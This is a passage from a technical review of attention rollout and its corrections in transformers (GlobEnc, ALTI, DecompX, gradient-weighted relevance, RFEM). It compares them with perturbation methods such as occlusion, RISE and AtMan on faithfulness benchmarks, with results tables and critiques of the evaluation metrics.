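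$$g(u) = \frac{u - \mathrm{mean}(u)}{s}\odot\gamma, \qquad N_{ij} = \big\lVert g_2\big(g_1(z_{i\leftarrow j} + [i=j]\,x_i)\big)\big\rVert$$

The bracket $[i=j]$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so it adds the residual only to a token's contribution to itself. GlobEnc then multiplies the matrices $N$ across layers as rollout does, but without mixing in the identity, because the lengths already include the residual. It leaves out the MLP because the non-linear step can't be split exactly into contributions from each token, though the MLP's output still affects the standard deviation in $g_2$.

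Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2, MNLI and HateXplain, a hate speech detection dataset. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each map with the gradient of the correct class's score, multiplied by the input. All the maps in the table are computed by multiplying matrices across layers.

| What the matrices contain | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual fixed at ½ (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
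| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, residual fixed at ½ | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths with the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second row keeps the raw attention weights and changes only how much of itself each token retains, so it isolates the error from the fixed ½. Correcting that error alone raised the correlation by 0.32 to 0.43. Replacing the weights with vector lengths raised it more on two of the three datasets, and making both changes raised it most.

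Adding only the first normalisation undid nearly all of the gain. On MNLI and HateXplain, the result was slightly worse than plain rollout, even though the calculation covered more of the layer. Modarressi and colleagues found that both normalisations have extreme learned scales in a few dimensions, but in opposite directions. They suspect that the second normalisation partly cancels the distortion from the first, so a map that includes only the first gives those dimensions far too much influence.

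Multiplying across layers also helped once the entries in each layer's matrix were corrected. On SST-2, GlobEnc's scores had a correlation of 0.41 when taken from the last layer alone and 0.77 when multiplied across all twelve layers. In Abnar and Zuidema's verb-number model, by contrast, the raw attention of layer 1 did almost as well as full rollout. The problem with rollout therefore seems to be more the matrices it multiplies than the multiplication.

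All of these figures measure agreement with gradients, so a perfect score would show that GlobEnc reproduces gradients, not that it improves on them.

### Measuring closeness instead of length

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, tested rollout, GlobEnc and their own correction, ALTI, by removing words. They objected to measuring contributions by vector length because a long vector may point in a direction that the other contributions cancel, and because a few dimensions with very large values can dominate the length. ALTI instead measures how close each token's contribution is to the layer's output.

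Let $y_i$ be token $i$'s vector after the attention block, including the residual and first normalisation, and let $T_{ij}$ be the part of it that comes from token $j$. ALTI calculates

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij}\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik}\rVert_1\big)}$$

and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. The subscript 1 means that the length is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's numbers, which gives extreme dimensions less influence than squaring them would.

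For example, suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (1, 3) and (0, −3), which add up to (4, 0). Their Euclidean lengths are 3, 3.2 and 3, so a length-based score divides the credit almost equally. ALTI instead uses Manhattan distance, by which the output has length 4 and the contributions are 1, 6 and 7 away from it. Only the first is closer than 4, so ALTI gives that token all the credit. This rule of thumb reflects the cancellation between the second and third tokens, but ignores the quarter of the output that the second token supplied.

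The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) and then sufficiency (lower is better) for BERT on three sentiment datasets and on verb number.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
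| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

Removing the words that ALTI ranked highest lowered BERT's confidence more than three times as much as removing rollout's choices. (For Yelp, a second table in the same paper gives ALTI a comprehensiveness of 0.221, still nearly three times rollout's.) The verb number result is the most striking because rollout had first looked promising on this kind of task. ALTI also led on SST-2 with RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

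GlobEnc beat rollout everywhere in the table but fell short of Integrated Gradients in most columns. On SST-2, its comprehensiveness score (0.174) was also lower than that of gradient times input (0.199), which Modarressi and colleagues had used as their standard.

Ferrando and colleagues also used the removal test on vector lengths with only the first normalisation, which had looked no better than rollout in the gradient comparison. Its comprehensiveness on SST-2 was 0.134, nearly twice rollout's, although on Yelp it was barely ahead (0.082 against 0.076). On verb number, it also beat GlobEnc (0.273 against 0.251). When they added the second normalisation to ALTI, the effect on SST-2 was negligible across ten BERT models with different random seeds. The rise from −0.21 to 0.77 in the gradient comparison therefore greatly overstates how much the second normalisation matters to BERT's predictions.

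Switching from length to closeness mattered more. With the same components, measuring closeness by Euclidean distance raised comprehensiveness on SST-2 from 0.134 to 0.300, and using the sum of absolute values instead raised the score to 0.317.

ALTI stops before the classifier, so it gives the same map for every class, and its advantage over rollout must come from better weights. Its lead over Integrated Gradients is less decisive than it looks. The gradient scores in the table reduce each word's vector to its length, which discards the signs of its values, and with only two classes, those signs carry most of the class information in a gradient.

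### Carrying the vectors through to the class score

GlobEnc and ALTI both reduce each contribution to a single number in every layer and multiply these numbers across layers. So, like rollout, they still credit a token for information that a later layer ignores.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors. At every layer $\ell$, they write a token's vector as a sum of parts, one for each input token $k$, and carry the parts forward separately. The classifier then turns the final parts into contributions to the score $y_c$ of class $c$:

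$$x_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^{(\ell)}, \qquad y_c = \sum_k y_{c\leftarrow k}$$

If a later layer doesn't use a part, that part drops out of the sum. The final contributions can be negative and can differ between classes, so DecompX could show that "cabinets" counts against "singular". DecompX needs neither vector lengths nor a backward pass.

DecompX also includes the MLP. One way to split a non-linear step among tokens is to treat it, for a given input, as multiplication by the ratio of its output to its input. If a unit turns 2 into 1, each token's part of the 2 is halved. The parts then add up to the unit's output, but the split is a convention, especially when a unit responds only to a combination of words.

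Modarressi and colleagues reported that DecompX consistently beat gradient-based and vector-based methods on standard faithfulness tests across several datasets. DecompX differs from GlobEnc in several ways, so that result alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from including the MLP, keeping the vectors or using the classifier.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) pursues the same goal more experimentally with Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the layer's output for another token changes. That output has already passed through the residual connection, both normalisations and the MLP, so the method doesn't need a formula to separate their effects.

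### Weighting attention by gradients and relevance

Chefer and colleagues start from the chosen class instead and calculate two quantities for every attention weight. The gradient $\nabla A$ is how much the class score would change if the weight increased slightly. The relevance $\rho$ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which gives the class a relevance of 1 and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions.

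LRP can become unstable at residual connections. If the two branches supply 100 and −99, they add up to 1, and LRP splits a relevance of 1 into shares of 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares in proportion to their absolute values, which here gives about 0.503 and 0.497 and keeps the total at 1.

They then replace each layer's rollout matrix with

$$G^{(\ell)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A^{(\ell,h)} \odot \rho^{(\ell,h)}\big)^+$$

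where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. The explanation is the CLS row of the product of these matrices. Discarding the negative products should leave only evidence for the chosen class, so the map for "singular" should highlight "key" and the map for "plural" should highlight "cabinets".

The formula also changes the balance between attention and the residual connection. The identity has a weight of one, and the rows of the second term need not sum to one. If the entries of that term are small, the product across layers is close to the identity plus the sum of the layers' second terms, so paths that pass through attention many times contribute little. Part of the improvement may come from reducing the contribution of these paths, which blur plain rollout.

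Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They masked 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels and measured the area under the top-1 accuracy curve. The maps in the table explain the predicted class.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
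| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| LRP to the input | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| LRP to the last attention layer | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Attention × relevance, all layers | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Gradient × relevance, last layer | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Gradient × relevance, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 |

The full method beat rollout on both tests, by 3.0 and 1.1 points. With this many images, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Still, when the least relevant pixels are removed first, plain rollout achieved most of the full method's improvement over last-layer attention. Rollout also did much better than Grad-CAM and ordinary LRP, although both of those methods use class information.

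The table includes two partial versions of the method, one without the gradient and one using only the last layer. Both beat rollout when the most relevant pixels were removed first but did slightly worse than rollout when the least relevant were removed first. The method needed both the gradient and the multiplication across layers to beat rollout on both tests.

Chefer and colleagues left perturbation methods such as RISE out of the comparison because they considered them too computationally demanding for tests on this scale and too different from their own method.

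### Better weights or knowledge of the class?

A gradient-weighted map could beat rollout because it weights tokens more accurately or because it uses the class. Chefer and colleagues also built their maps for the true class instead of the predicted one. Rollout doesn't use the class, so its map stayed the same, while their method's scores improved to 16.04 and 55.04, increasing its lead to 4.0 and 1.9 points.

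That extra point shows that the maps respond to the class, but it exaggerates their value as explanations. When the model misclassifies an image, a map built from the correct label uses information that the model's prediction doesn't contain. It can preserve evidence for the right answer and so raise accuracy as other pixels are removed. The scores for the predicted class are therefore a fairer comparison with rollout.

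On the breast scans, class information seems to explain nearly all of the gain on deletion, because gradient rollout lost its lead over plain rollout once Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over classes. On text, however, ALTI improved greatly on rollout without any class information. The two findings are compatible because gradient weighting relies largely on the gradient to account for the value vectors and normalisation, whereas ALTI calculates their effect directly.

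The gradient also contributes information that isn't specific to a class. In the sign tests by Liu and colleagues, multiplying attention by the gradient's magnitude, without its sign, removed many violations. Large gradients help identify heads and tokens that affect the output at all.

In *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used gradients to correct the residual share as well. In each layer, they multiplied the token vectors before and after attention by their gradients, kept the positive values, and used the relative sizes to weight the residual and attention. On a model that answers questions about images, these weights gave better results than a fixed ½ when the researchers masked words. The full method beat rollout when they masked parts of the image, and beat GenAtt, a later method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, when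 they masked words, but it did not beat both methods on both kinds of input.

### Changing how the heads combine

Some recent corrections leave the attention weights unchanged but change how rollout combines the heads. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* does this for models that process video and text together. It weights each head by finding the largest attention weight from each token to any visual token, averaging these maxima, and dividing by the highest average in the layer.

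The paper tested the maps by using them to guide SAM2, a segmentation model, towards an object described in words. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a combined score for region overlap and outline accuracy rose from 68.4 with plain rollout to 75.2 with weighted heads on the Ref-DAVIS dataset, and from 56.8 to 63.9 on ReasonVOS. Leaving out early layers also helped, as it did in the bandwidth experiments by Im and colleagues. Starting at layer 14 of 28 gave 75.2 on Ref-DAVIS, compared with 69.2 from layer 7.

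The same system makes its maps specific to an object without using gradients. It prompts the model once about the object and once about the background, then subtracts the background rollout map from the object map, which cancels any attention sink that is equally bright in both. This raised the Ref-DAVIS score from 61.9 to 75.2, about twice the gain from weighting the heads. All these scores measure localisation rather than faithfulness.

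Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, did test how the model responds. Their method, RFEM, filters rollout maps statistically. It first computes a separate rollout for each head number across all layers. For head $h$, it then takes the mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the resulting matrix and keeps only the entries that reach

$$\mu_h + K\sigma_h$$

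where $K$ is a constant that the user chooses. Entries that pass become 1 and the rest become 0. RFEM adds up these filtered matrices, weighting each by the largest value in that head's rollout. RFEM-Class multiplies the attention weights by their gradients before the rollout.

The filter removes faint background, but patches that fall below every head's threshold all score zero, so the map can't rank them. RFEM also matches heads across layers by number, although the numbering is arbitrary.

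Ayyar and colleagues compared the methods on MexCulture, which contains photographs of Mexican buildings, and on 1,000 SALICON scenes, which usually contain several objects. They included AttnLRP, a 2024 version of relevance propagation with new rules for attention and normalisation. It passes relevance all the way back to the input instead of correcting rollout's matrices.

| Method | MexCulture deletion | MexCulture insertion | SALICON deletion | SALICON insertion |
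|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.345 | 0.848 | 0.324 | 0.517 |
| RFEM | 0.323 | 0.867 | 0.323 | 0.518 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.282 | 0.878 | 0.321 | 0.518 |
| Gradient × relevance | 0.325 | 0.867 | 0.325 | 0.518 |
| AttnLRP | 0.315 | 0.552 | 0.312 | 0.515 |

On MexCulture, filtering lowered the deletion AUC by 0.022, and the gradients lowered it by another 0.041. On insertion, filtering contributed more than the gradients did. RFEM, which uses no class information, matched the gradient-and-relevance method of Chefer and colleagues on both tests.

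On SALICON, rollout and its corrections scored almost the same. Most differences were about 0.001, too small to mean much with 1,000 images, and the method of Chefer and colleagues was marginally worse than plain rollout on deletion. Only AttnLRP clearly beat rollout on deletion, and it didn't improve on insertion. On MexCulture, its insertion score was far below rollout's. The standard deviation was 0.445, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1, so AttnLRP must have done very well on some images and very badly on others. This may reflect a problem with this particular model or set-up.

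AttnLRP did best on a third test, in which Ayyar and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Their score rises with the difference between the results of removing the most relevant regions first and removing the least relevant first. AttnLRP scored 8.69, RFEM-Class 8.33, RFEM 8.05 and a random map 0.02. Rollout and the method of Chefer and colleagues both scored lower than RFEM.

The corrections also differ in speed. On ViT-B/16, rollout took 0.011 seconds per image and RFEM 0.012, compared with 0.030 for RFEM-Class, 0.09 for AttnLRP and 0.18 for the method of Chefer and colleagues. Chefer's method took about sixteen times as long as rollout and gave a clear gain on the photographs of buildings, but none on the scenes with several objects.

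## How do rollout and averaged attention compare with gradient-free perturbation methods?

Rollout takes only one forward pass, but it doesn't measure how the model's output would change if the input were different. Perturbation methods, which also need no gradients, hide or weaken parts of the input, run the model again and score each part by the change in the output. They usually do better than rollout on perturbation tests, but they take many more forward passes, and the tests resemble the methods because both change the input and measure the effect on the output.

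### Ways to disturb the input

Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time and records how far the model's confidence falls. Abnar and Zuidema's blank-out does this with words. An input of $n$ tokens takes $n + 1$ passes, one for the original and one for each hidden token, so ViT-B/16 needs 197 passes for its 196 patches. Hiding one part at a time misses redundant evidence. In the earlier example with two goldfish, confidence is 0.9 if at least one fish is visible and 0.1 otherwise, so hiding either fish alone doesn't lower it.

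RISE avoids this problem by hiding many regions at once. It multiplies the image $x$ by random masks $M_i$, records the model's confidence $f_c$ in class $c$ each time, and averages the masks, weighted by that confidence:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_i)\, M_i$$

RISE gives a region a high score if the model tends to be confident when that region is visible. Suppose each region of the goldfish image is visible in half of the masks. When the first fish is visible, confidence is always 0.9, so its score is ½ × 0.9 = 0.45. When a background region is visible, at least one fish is visible three times out of four, so the mean confidence is 0.7 and the region's score is ½ × 0.7 = 0.35. RISE therefore ranks both fish above the background, which is the best possible order for both deletion and insertion.

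LIME also runs the model on randomly masked copies. It then fits a linear model that predicts the confidence based on which parts are visible, and uses the coefficients as scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, which score each part by the average change in confidence when that part is added, over all orders of adding the parts. In the goldfish image, SHAP gives each fish 0.4 and the background zero. LIME gives the same scores if it counts all masks equally. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of visible parts, which for 196 patches means about 10⁵⁹ images. SHAP must therefore use a sample or an approximation. Some approximations, such as Gradient SHAP, need a backward pass, so they are not gradient-free.

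Two other methods intervene inside the transformer. One, value zeroing, removes a single token's value vector in a layer but keeps that layer's attention weights. It measures the change in the other tokens' vectors instead of in a class score, so its result is the same for every class. Each test recomputes a single layer, so testing every token in every layer takes about as much computation as $n$ full passes.

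*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) weakens the attention to a token instead. The method, AtMan, multiplies the scores in the token's column by 0.1 before the softmax, in every head and layer, and measures how much the model's loss on a target text rises. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the target "fries" had a loss of 1.72, or a probability of about 0.18. Suppressing "burgers" raised the loss most.

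Multiplying by 0.1 moves every score towards zero, so it lowers positive scores but raises negative ones. A score of −3 becomes −0.3, which makes the token's exponential in the softmax about 15 times as large. AtMan can therefore increase the attention to a token it is meant to suppress. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried adding a constant to the scores, which worked slightly better when they suppressed one token at a time but slightly worse when they suppressed groups. Groups matter for images, where one object covers many patches, so AtMan suppresses each patch together with any others whose embeddings are similar enough.

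### What the extra passes cost

| Method | What it changes | Forward passes for $n$ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Head-averaged attention, rollout | Nothing | 1 |
| Occlusion | One input token at a time | $n + 1$ |
| AtMan | Attention to one token at a time | $n + 1$ |
| Value zeroing | One value vector in one layer | Equivalent to about $n + 1$ |
| RISE | Random parts of the image | Chosen by the user, often thousands |
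| LIME, sampled SHAP | Random sets of tokens | Chosen by the user |

Ayyar and colleagues measured 0.011 seconds per image for rollout. At that speed, 4,000 passes for RISE would take about 44 seconds if they ran one after another, but they are independent, so a computer can run many at once. Deiseroth and colleagues used AtMan to explain all 144 image tokens of a typical prompt in one to three seconds, about ten times as long as the gradient method of Chefer and colleagues. But AtMan needed little more memory than an ordinary forward pass, while the gradient method needed more than twice as much and failed on a model with 34 billion parameters when limited to 80 gigabytes.

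Deiseroth and colleagues rejected LIME and SHAP for large language models because they expected these methods to need several hundred thousand forward passes. LIME can run with fewer samples, but its scores become noisier. Researchers have since applied it to models with up to nine billion parameters.

Occlusion and RISE have a practical advantage over rollout because they need only the model's output. They work with fused attention and with models that expose their probabilities but not their internals.

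### Defects on semiconductor wafers

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared rollout with RISE on maps of semiconductor wafers. Each map is a 64 by 64 grid that marks chips as working or defective, and a classifier assigns it to one of nine classes, such as "scratch", "edge ring" or no defect pattern. As the classifier, they trained ViT-Tiny from scratch. This small vision transformer has twelve layers and splits each map into 256 patches. In the deletion and insertion tests, they set hidden pixels to zero, the value that marks the empty background around a wafer. RISE used 4,000 masks per map. The table gives the results for 198 maps from one training run.

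| Map for ViT-Tiny | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| Rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.818 |

RISE was clearly best on both the deletion and insertion tests. Rollout achieved about two thirds of RISE's improvement over random on deletion and a slightly smaller share on insertion, but it needed only one pass instead of 4,000.

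Grad-CAM's near-random score is surprising, because it was among the best methods on Poolpol and colleagues' breast scans. The way Jia and colleagues applied it may explain the score. They used the last transformer layer and published an example in which the map was blank. If they took the gradients at that layer's output, a blank map is expected, because the classifier uses only the CLS vector. The patch vectors that leave the last layer therefore don't affect the class score, and their gradients are zero. In that case, the score would reflect a failure of this set-up and wouldn't show that Grad-CAM is generally unsuitable for vision transformers.

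Another experiment in the supplement replaced rollout with head-averaged attention from the last layer. Across three training runs, the deletion AUC averaged 0.367 for the last layer and 0.211 for rollout. The worst run for rollout (0.223) was far better than the best for the last layer (0.340), so random variation in training doesn't explain the difference. Jia and colleagues didn't mix the identity into the last layer's map, but doing so would not have changed the order of the patches. The improvement must therefore come from the other eleven layers. This is much stronger evidence for combining layers than the results on breast scans, where rollout and last-layer attention scored almost the same.

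Jia and colleagues also compared rollout on ViT-Tiny with Grad-CAM on two convolutional networks and Swin-Tiny. Rollout's average deletion AUC was 0.211, while Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.432 to 0.525. They see this as support for their hypothesis that an explanation tends to be more faithful when it uses the model's own internal operations, such as attention. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four classifiers, but this doesn't explain the gap, because on 140 maps that all four classified correctly, rollout scored 0.216 and Grad-CAM between 0.452 and 0.554.

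The comparison is less impressive because Grad-CAM did so poorly. On the convolutional networks, it scored about the same as a random ranking or worse. On Swin-Tiny, its map had only four cells, too few to locate a small defect. When Jia and colleagues applied RISE to all four classifiers, the deletion AUCs were all between 0.091 and 0.130, so the large differences in the first comparison came mainly from the explanation methods rather than the classifiers.

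Rollout lost its lead when Jia and colleagues blurred the top-ranked pixels instead of setting them to zero. Its deletion AUC rose from 0.221 to 0.693, while Grad-CAM scored 0.559 and 0.681 on the convolutional networks and 0.700 on Swin-Tiny. They suggest that the classifier can still recognise a compact group of defects after blurring, so the test would penalise a map that had found the right place. The classifiers may also react differently to blurred images. Without a random ranking tested with the same blur, it is unclear whether rollout still did better than chance.

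Jia and colleagues tested RISE only with the zero fill. RISE's masks also set the hidden parts of the image to zero, so RISE led on the wafer maps in a test that used its own masking operation.

### Photographs of damaged objects

Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials, with the defects outlined. This time they trained classifiers, already pretrained on ImageNet, to distinguish defective items from good ones. The results for ViT-Tiny come from a single training run and 200 defective items.

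| Map for ViT-Tiny | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Overlap with defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.857 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rollout | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.244 |
| RISE | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.116 |

RISE did better on deletion, but rollout did better on insertion and overlapped more with the marked defects. The overlap score is the area that the map and the defect share, divided by the total area they cover together. Jia and colleagues counted the brighter half of each map as highlighted, which keeps the score low for small defects. If a defect covers a tenth of the photograph, a map that highlights all of it scores only 0.2, while a random half would score about 0.09. Rollout's higher overlap is still a real difference, but overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

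RISE did much worse with finer masks. Its deletion AUC was 0.656 with an 8 by 8 grid, 0.989 with 16 by 16 and 0.914 with 32 by 32, although Jia and colleagues tested the finer grids on only 50 photographs. A finer grid has more cells to score with the same 4,000 masks, so the estimates become noisier.

That doesn't fully explain a value of 0.989. If confidence had fallen to zero in the last of the 20 steps, the area would have been at most about 0.975. The classifier must have stayed fairly confident in its original answer even when the photograph was blank. It may therefore treat a zero-filled area as a defect, which would make deletion a poor test for this task. So RISE's lead of 0.114 on deletion is weaker evidence than the similar lead on the wafer maps.

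RISE also did worse than Grad-CAM on the other classifiers, Swin-Tiny and the convolutional networks. Its deletion AUC, where lower is better, was between 0.709 and 0.938, while Grad-CAM's was between 0.413 and 0.671. A method that measures how the model responds to hidden regions can therefore still score poorly on a test that hides regions.

### Finding objects and answers with AtMan

Deiseroth and colleagues compared AtMan with rollout using localisation tests instead of perturbation tests. For images, they gave MAGMA, a model with about six billion parameters that generates text from pictures, OpenImages pictures to describe by completing "This is a picture of", and checked whether each map highlighted the object's outline. For text, they asked GPT-J questions from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage containing the answer, and checked whether each map highlighted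 the answer.

Both models are decoders, which have no CLS token, so Deiseroth and colleagues added the target text to the end of the prompt and aggregated rollout only from the positions of that text. With this change, different target texts can produce different maps, because their tokens attend to different parts of the prompt. But rollout still does not use the probabilities the model assigns to the target.

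| Map | OpenImages precision | OpenImages recall | SQuAD precision | SQuAD recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 43.6 | 1.3 | 23.1 | 53.4 |
| AtMan | 65.5 | 13.7 | 73.7 | 93.4 |

The main results in the same paper list AtMan's recall on OpenImages as 15.7 instead of 13.7. Precision here is the percentage of the map's total weight that falls inside the marked area. Recall is the average brightness inside that area, as a percentage of the map's brightest point.

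Under these definitions, a map that gave every image patch the same weight would have a precision of about 56, because the marked objects cover 56 per cent of the image on average. Rollout scored well below that, and AtMan less than ten points above it. On SQuAD, the marked answer averages 3.4 tokens in a passage of about 153, so a uniform map would score about 2. Rollout did much better than that, though far worse than AtMan.

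Rollout did poorly on images because it put very large weights on the last two image patches, whatever they showed. An extremely large weight on one patch outside the object also makes the weights inside the object look small by comparison, which explains the recall of 1.3. Removing the last patch raised the scores but left that patch without an explanation.

Deiseroth and colleagues suspect that the causal mask makes rollout favour the last image patches. In theory, the mask should make rollout favour the first token instead. However, only the last patches can draw on almost the whole image, so the text tokens may have attended to them as a summary of it. The experiment doesn't test this possibility.

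AtMan also had an advantage on OpenImages, because Deiseroth and colleagues chose its two main settings using a sample of the same dataset. On SQuAD, rollout was much worse at locating the answers than both AtMan and the gradient method of Chefer and colleagues. The gradient method's precision of 72.7 was almost the same as AtMan's, so the SQuAD result doesn't show that gradient-free methods are better in general.

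### Comparisons on language models

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested rollout and several perturbation methods on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The paper's own method, also called Noiser, adds random noise to one token's vector at a time and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls. It uses the largest amount of noise that can be added to any token without changing the model's answer, so that the altered inputs don't become too unusual.

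The three tasks were completing facts ("LeBron James professionally plays the sport of"), predicting a word from a related earlier word despite a distracting sentence between them, and continuing Wikipedia biographies. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues scored the methods with soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and sets the others to zero, while soft comprehensiveness sets each token to zero with that probability and keeps the others. They reported the logarithm of each method's score relative to random attributions, so a value below zero is worse than random. The table averages these values over the six models.

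| Method | Facts | Related words | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention, mean over heads | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Rollout | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

On the facts task, both attention methods scored below random for four of the six models. Occlusion did better than both methods on every task, and by a wide margin on two tasks. Multiplying attention across layers was not clearly better than using only the last layer.

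The figures for related words probably contain an error. For eight of the ten methods that Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared, the scores on two Gemma models of different sizes are identical to four decimal places. Without the Gemma models, the averages are 0.83 for last-layer attention, 0.85 for rollout, 0.80 for LIME and 2.79 for occlusion, so occlusion's large lead doesn't depend on the suspicious values.

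The scoring method is a more serious problem. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that soft sufficiency rewards methods for giving many words high scores, because high scores keep more of the text. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 17 words and 0.052 for last-layer attention and 8 words and 0.032 for value zeroing. A method can therefore score below random just because it concentrates its weight on a few words. Rollout does this in decoders, where the first token receives most of the weight, so its scores in the Noiser comparison may reflect the metric's bias as well as the quality of its ranking.

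Huang and Chan's correction raises each score $s_i$ to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, if two words have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, 50 per cent of the words are kept on average. Squaring the scores gives 0.81 and 0.01, which lowers the average to 41 per cent without changing the ranking of the words. Huang and Chan varied $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculated the area under the resulting curve.

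With this correction, value zeroing had no clear advantage over last-layer attention on the two models Huang and Chan tested. Higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness in this version. Across five datasets, average sufficiency on the two models was 0.493 and 0.461 for attention, 0.495 and 0.463 for value zeroing, and 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. Average comprehensiveness was 0.768 and 0.507 for attention, 0.766 and 0.516 for value zeroing, and 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. Both methods were better than random scores at finding words that preserve the model's output, but did about as well as random scores at finding words whose removal changes it. ReAGent, which replaces words with plausible alternatives from a second language model, had lower sufficiency than attention on both models, though Huang and Chan limited its number of passes to save computation.

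Their comparison shows that the deficit of attention methods on language models can shrink or vanish when the scoring changes, but it doesn't include rollout, so we can't tell from it how much of rollout's deficit in the Noiser results would remain. Rankings also varied in *ICE* (2026). Attention scored higher than gradients on a Qwen model in German (82.7 against 80.4 per cent) but much lower on LFM2 in French (59.6 against 73.4 per cent), and the results also depended on how the test altered the text.

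*Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports that its method, which compares a model's activations on a text with its activations on other texts, was more faithful than raw attention and rollout on models including GPT-2 and Llama 2. As with the Noiser results, the researchers were evaluating their own method.

### When the method resembles the test

Occlusion and the first step of the deletion test both hide one part of the input and measure the fall in confidence. If both use the same fill, the part that occlusion ranks first is by definition the one whose removal lowers confidence most in that step. RISE samples the model's response to partly hidden images, which the deletion and insertion tests also record. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE and both tests in the same paper. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), "RISE" is itself the name of a test,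 which removes sentences from a prompt in the order of their scores.

In the linear model that Picard and colleagues analysed, occlusion with zeros would get a perfect score on a deletion test that also replaces inputs with zeros, because both measure the same changes in output, but not on a test that adds noise.

This is arguably what a faithful explanation should do. If faithfulness means predicting how interventions on the input change the output, a method that measures those changes should have an advantage. Occlusion's perfect score on a linear model is also correct, as long as the question is how setting pixels to zero would change the output. Rollout has no such measurements, and its failure to predict the effects of hiding a patch is a real weakness for anyone who wants to know those effects.

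The reply is less convincing when the model reacts to the fill. If a classifier treats a zero-filled square as a defect, both RISE and a zero-fill test will measure that reaction, and their agreement will look like evidence about the original photograph. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this objection to perturbation methods in general. Training the model on masked inputs would address the objection, but few of the models in these comparisons were trained that way.

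The resemblance can't account for all the evidence, though. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues ran a second test on the fact-completion task that doesn't perturb the explained model. They gave a separate, larger language model the half of the words that each method ranked highest, and counted how often it could guess the missing word. It succeeded for 51 per cent of examples with occlusion's words, 45 per cent with Noiser's, 39 per cent with LIME's, 31 per cent with last-layer attention's and 16 per cent with rollout's. This test can't establish faithfulness, because it measures whether the words are useful to another model, but it doesn't favour occlusion by repeating the operation that occlusion uses to rank words.

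For short inputs, checking a rollout map with occlusion takes little compute. A 20-token sentence needs 21 forward passes, or 41 with two different fills. If hiding the tokens that rollout ranks highest barely changes the output with either fill, the map may be wrong, or the evidence may be redundant, which can be tested by hiding several tokens together.
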